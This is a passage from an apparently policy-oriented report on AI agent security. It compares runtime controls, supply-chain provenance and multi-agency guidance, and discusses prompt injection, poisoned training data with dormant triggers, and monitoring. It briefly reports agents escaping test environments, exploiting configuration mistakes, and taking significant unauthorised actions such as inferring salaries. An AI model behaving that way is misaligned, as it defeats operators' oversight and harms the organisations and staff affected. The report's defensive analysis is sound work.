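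Wallsten and Oh Lam are more specific about controls. They found that the most frequently recommended combination was least privilege, isolation and runtime governance, meaning rules and monitoring that apply while the agent works. They name Booz Allen, Autodesk, Palo Alto Networks, Red Hat and Splunk as supporters. Their list of the seven most repeated requests includes standardised evaluation and an enforcement layer outside the model, but not the review of third-party components. Some filers did raise provenance, mainly for data. Nielsen, for example, proposed "Data Nutrition Labels".

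This is the clearest sign that expert opinion leans towards runtime controls, but it is rough. Wallsten and Oh Lam don't say how many filings recommended each control, and they present their review as a selection of filings they found noteworthy. Runtime controls may also be popular because an operator can apply them without anyone else's cooperation.

### What the filers sell

Cognition sells Devin, a coding agent that runs in the cloud. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, the company urged NIST in its filing to prefer virtual machines to containers. Cognition's *What We Learned Building Cloud Agents* makes the same case to customers, warning that one compromised session can reach every other container's files, passwords and connections. An intruder would first have to break through the kernel that the containers share, but the concern is reasonable for anyone who runs many agents on one machine.

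The Frontier Model Forum (2026), whose members develop advanced models, puts more weight on the model and its harness, the software around it. In its filing, the Forum argues that conventional controls can govern an agent's environment and tools but were not designed for risks inside the model or harness. It wants fixed rules combined with "dynamic, reasoning-based defenses", and asks NIST to support research on prompt injection and realistic adversarial testing.

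One of the forum's four main concerns, poisoned training data, is hard for an operator to address. It can give a model a behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears in ordinary input. An operator can limit the damage with a sandbox but usually can't inspect the training data, so prevention has to start with the model's developer.

In *AI agents are handling real money*, Consensys, which makes the cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask, calls for building security into the architecture instead of patching it in later. It wants NIST to distinguish agents that have unrestricted control of a wallet's keys from agents with limited permissions that the owner can revoke. Even if both ran in identical sandboxes, someone who hijacked the first kind could empty the wallet. The important choice is how much control to give the agent, which is made at the design stage, although the resulting limit takes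 effect at runtime.

Other filers combine the two approaches. BSA, a software trade group, told NIST that businesses should verify the supply chain of their agents' code and monitor the agents in real time. *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the national security think tank FDD, cites the lessons about access control and supply-chain integrity that the US government learned from adopting networked computers.

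Filers often recommend the kind of product they sell. Okta, which sells identity management, wants agents to have "first-class digital identities". Elastic, whose software analyses security logs, proposed an operations centre that learns an agent's normal behaviour and isolates the agent if that behaviour changes. Such advice may still be sound, because a company usually knows most about the part of the system it works on, but a count of recommendations partly measures which industries chose to reply.

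Advice is more persuasive when it goes against the filer's interest. The Frontier Model Forum's members sell models, yet the Forum calls prompt injection "a currently unsolved weakness" in its filing. This admission also partly serves its members, because if no model can resist every attack, some of the responsibility moves to whoever deploys it. The Foundation for American Innovation sells no agents but still favours runtime oversight, so commercial interest can't be the only reason for that view.

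Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that any one company could shape the rules now, because the filers work on many different parts of an agent. They worry more about what happens once NIST chooses a design, such as one for agent identity. Other companies would then have to build to it, and the company that proposed it would gain a lasting advantage.

Even a voluntary standard might still shut out small companies, because courts could use it to judge negligence, insurers could base their terms on it, and federal buyers could require it. ACT, an association of app developers, was the only filer to warn directly that guidance written with the largest companies in mind could have this effect.

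Most trade groups still asked for voluntary guidance. TechNet, which represents technology companies, argued that rigid rules could lock in methods before anyone knows which work best. Few studies compare the methods, which supports that argument, though TechNet's members would also save money if it succeeded.

### What supply-chain practitioners want

People who work on software supply chains would extend provenance records beyond code packages. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) summarises a meeting on 15 September 2025 at which ten practitioners from eight companies discussed keeping such records for models, datasets, fine-tuning and the actions of agents. A model's record might include the sources of its training data and fingerprints of its files. A record of an agent's actions would be made at runtime and could later help a reviewer trace a suspicious change in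 a program to the agent that made it.

Some of the companies already blocked or tightly limited MCP connections to internal systems. They worried that a tool able to fetch code from a company's repositories, or even its documents, adds to the supply chain in ways that are hard to see. Participants also suggested letting only experienced developers use agents for high-impact work such as changing code, and giving junior engineers read-only agents.

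One protection that participants favoured is a runtime control called a network-isolated build. The build process downloads its components and then loses its outbound connection, so a malicious component can't send anything out during the rest of the build. Participants considered this more reliable than depending only on policies or package reputation scores. It would not protect a developer who installs the same component on an ordinary laptop.

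Another idea was to compare the capabilities of a new version of a package with those of the previous version. This might have flagged the unauthorised Cline release, whose only change was a script that installed another program. But it might have missed the malicious version of postmark-mcp, because that tool already needed to send email.

Many participants were unsure how to apply SLSA, a framework that grades how well a build process protects software from tampering, and verifying provenance records at scale remained difficult. The meeting's rules barred Rahman and colleagues from naming the participants or their employers, so readers can't check what those companies sell. The meeting was about supply chains, so the participants' interest in provenance is weak evidence that it matters more than a good sandbox.

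### Guidance from six cyber agencies

The most detailed government advice for organisations adopting agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate published in May 2026 with the US agencies CISA and NSA and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance divides its advice into four stages and names the main audience for each. In the table, vendors are companies that sell agents and operators are organisations that use them.

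| Stage | Main audience | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Developers | Give each agent its own verifiable identity; build in points where people can intervene; use several overlapping controls |
| Development | Developers and vendors | Test at different levels of autonomy; red-team in a sandbox; manage third-party components; allow a return to an earlier version |
| Deployment | Vendors and operators | Model the threats; increase access in phases; isolate agents and deny them write access to logs |
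| Operation | Vendors and operators | Monitor internal steps as well as outputs; require approval for high-impact actions; check permissions at every request |

The agencies place threat modelling at deployment, whereas many designers do it first. They do so because adding an agent can change the risks to the whole system it joins, which the agent's original developer can't fully know. They also expect readers to use the advice for other stages as well as their own. For example, operators can use the design advice when choosing an agent, and developers can use the deployment advice to make sure their products support it.

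One invented scenario in the guidance shows why the agencies want controls at every stage. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at deployment. An attacker later compromises a minor tool the agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. Better checks on the tool might have prevented the compromise, and narrower permissions would have limited the damage.

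#### Third-party components

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend managing third-party components during development. They advise checking that each component is current and from a trusted source, keeping a register of approved components, and using software bills of materials when buying agents. They also recommend limiting agents to approved versions of approved tools and verifying these regularly.

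Keeping a component up to date can conflict with pinning it to one version. An old version may contain a known flaw, but a new one may be malicious, as the sixteenth version of postmark-mcp was. A list of approved versions can reconcile the two if somebody checks each update promptly. If nobody has time, the list will either fall out of date or include versions that were approved without a proper check.

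The same part of the guidance recommends that operators log how agents use tools at runtime, and that software automatically reduce an agent's permissions if it behaves unexpectedly. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges. The agencies also want standard tool descriptions without persuasive language, because such language makes an agent more likely to choose a tool.

#### Low-risk tasks only

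The agencies' most restrictive advice is to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Even for repetitive work, they suggest that organisations first consider simplifying or dropping the process. Until security methods and standards mature, they would prioritise containing risk and being able to reverse mistakes over efficiency.

This limit reduces the damage from a failure whatever its cause, including unforeseen ones. It also excludes much of what people want agents to do. For example, it is hard to call a coding agent low-risk if it works on a company's main product or on a computer that holds publishing keys. The agencies acknowledge that agents already support critical infrastructure and defence, and their guidance includes advice on approving high-stakes actions. That advice is best read as protection for organisations that use agents for riskier work than the agencies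 recommend.

The agencies suggest human approval for actions where mistakes would have serious consequences, such as sending data out over a network. This advice could be hard to follow as written, because requiring a person to approve every outside connection would probably cause approval fatigue. A list of permitted addresses could handle routine connections and leave only unusual ones for a person to judge.

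The guidance also doesn't rank its measures or estimate how much harm each would prevent, so a team that can make only one improvement this year gets little help in choosing it.

### New US practices for tests

After agents escaped from several test environments, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published separate, voluntary guidance in October for organisations that train and test agents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to write that instead of "artificial intelligence". It doesn't imply that the systems are more capable than other advanced AI. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing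 sandboxes for model tests.

The document treats supply-chain management and secure development as established groundwork. Most of the technical controls it lists are runtime limits, such as a strict list of permitted network addresses, a monitored gateway for any connection, and a way to stop an agent quickly. It tells organisations to expect agents to often find and exploit configuration mistakes, and to test the controls with people and AI before relying on them.

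NIST, NSA and CISA also respond to Anthropic's and Microsoft's complaint that NIST's definition of a security incident doesn't fit harm by authorised agents. The October document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the operator's stated or implied rules. The case of the agent that worked out employees' salaries from documents it was allowed to read could meet this definition.

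A successful prompt injection generally would not count as a control incident, because the agencies treat an attacker's instructions as instructions. An organisation that recorded only control incidents would therefore omit the threat that, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam, the filers ranked first. It needs to record ordinary security incidents as well.

### Existing standards and the planned overlays

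NIST SP 800-218A covers secure development of generative AI, and SP 800-53 catalogues security and privacy controls for information systems in general. A company that trains a model would start with SP 800-218A, while one that connects an agent to its payroll system would find more in SP 800-53.

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020) covers both the strength of a control and the grounds for confidence in it. This division doesn't exactly match the one between earlier-stage and runtime controls. A sandbox, for example, is a runtime control whose strength is how well it blocks forbidden access, but confidence in it comes partly from testing it before anyone depends on it.

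SP 800-53 covers systems of every kind, so NIST plans to adapt it through control overlays. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls and guidance tailored from a general baseline. For example, an overlay might explain what a general requirement for least privilege means for an agent that reads email from strangers and can also make payments.

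NIST proposed five SP 800-53 control overlays for AI in August 2025, including one for single agents, one for systems of several agents and one for AI developers. Fourteen months later, operators still had no agent overlay to apply. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated on 20 October 2026, lists the original concept paper and a January outline for predictive AI, but no draft for agents.

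The delay matters because Wallsten and Oh Lam found that the most common position in the filings was for NIST to extend its existing frameworks in this way instead of creating a new one. The filers were largely endorsing a plan NIST had announced almost seven months before the comment deadline. The planned overlays will also draw on SP 800-218A, so they could eventually bring development and operation closer together.

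NIST has made more progress on a shared vocabulary. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to reduce them, organised partly by the stage of the lifecycle at which an attack occurs and open for comment until 18 December. The draft is meant to inform later standards, so operators can use it to describe a threat but will need other guidance to decide how to respond.

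### Different advice for different organisations

Experts seem to disagree partly because they are advising people who control different parts of an agent. For example, a company might use a model from one supplier and an email tool from another.

| Organisation | What it can change | What it usually can't control |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data, resistance to prompt injection, published test results | Which mailboxes and passwords the agent receives |
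| Tool maker | What the tool can do, how it checks each request, how it releases updates | Which other tools the agent has |
| Operator | Access, approvals, monitoring, choice of components and versions | How the developer trained the model; what a remote tool does with data |

The advice for model developers, tool makers and operators differs but is consistent, and each piece would look incomplete if it were meant for everyone. Model developers should keep improving resistance to prompt injection, and operators should assume that this resistance will sometimes fail. Similarly, tool makers should secure their release process, but operators should still check updates in case an attacker gets through.

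The roles can overlap. Anthropic develops a model, a harness and tools, and also runs agents internally, so advice for all three groups applies to it. A small business that turns on an agent in its office software may be only an operator, and may depend largely on the vendor's default settings.

Dividing the work can also leave gaps. A developer may review every tool supplied with an agent, and the operator may then add one that nobody has reviewed. The operator may also assume that the model's developer has tested how the agent handles hostile email, when that developer tested only the model. In its request, NIST asked what information suppliers should pass on, and the AI Agent Index found that few developers publish safety test results. An operator without those results has more reason to depend on limits it can set and check itself.

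Some recommendations conflict over how much an organisation should entrust to an agent before there is good evidence that security controls work, although they call for many of the same controls. TechNet wants guidance that helps companies deploy agents "securely and at scale", and NIST, in its request, presented better security partly as a way to speed adoption. CISA, NSA and four foreign agencies advised organisations to keep agents away from sensitive work for now.
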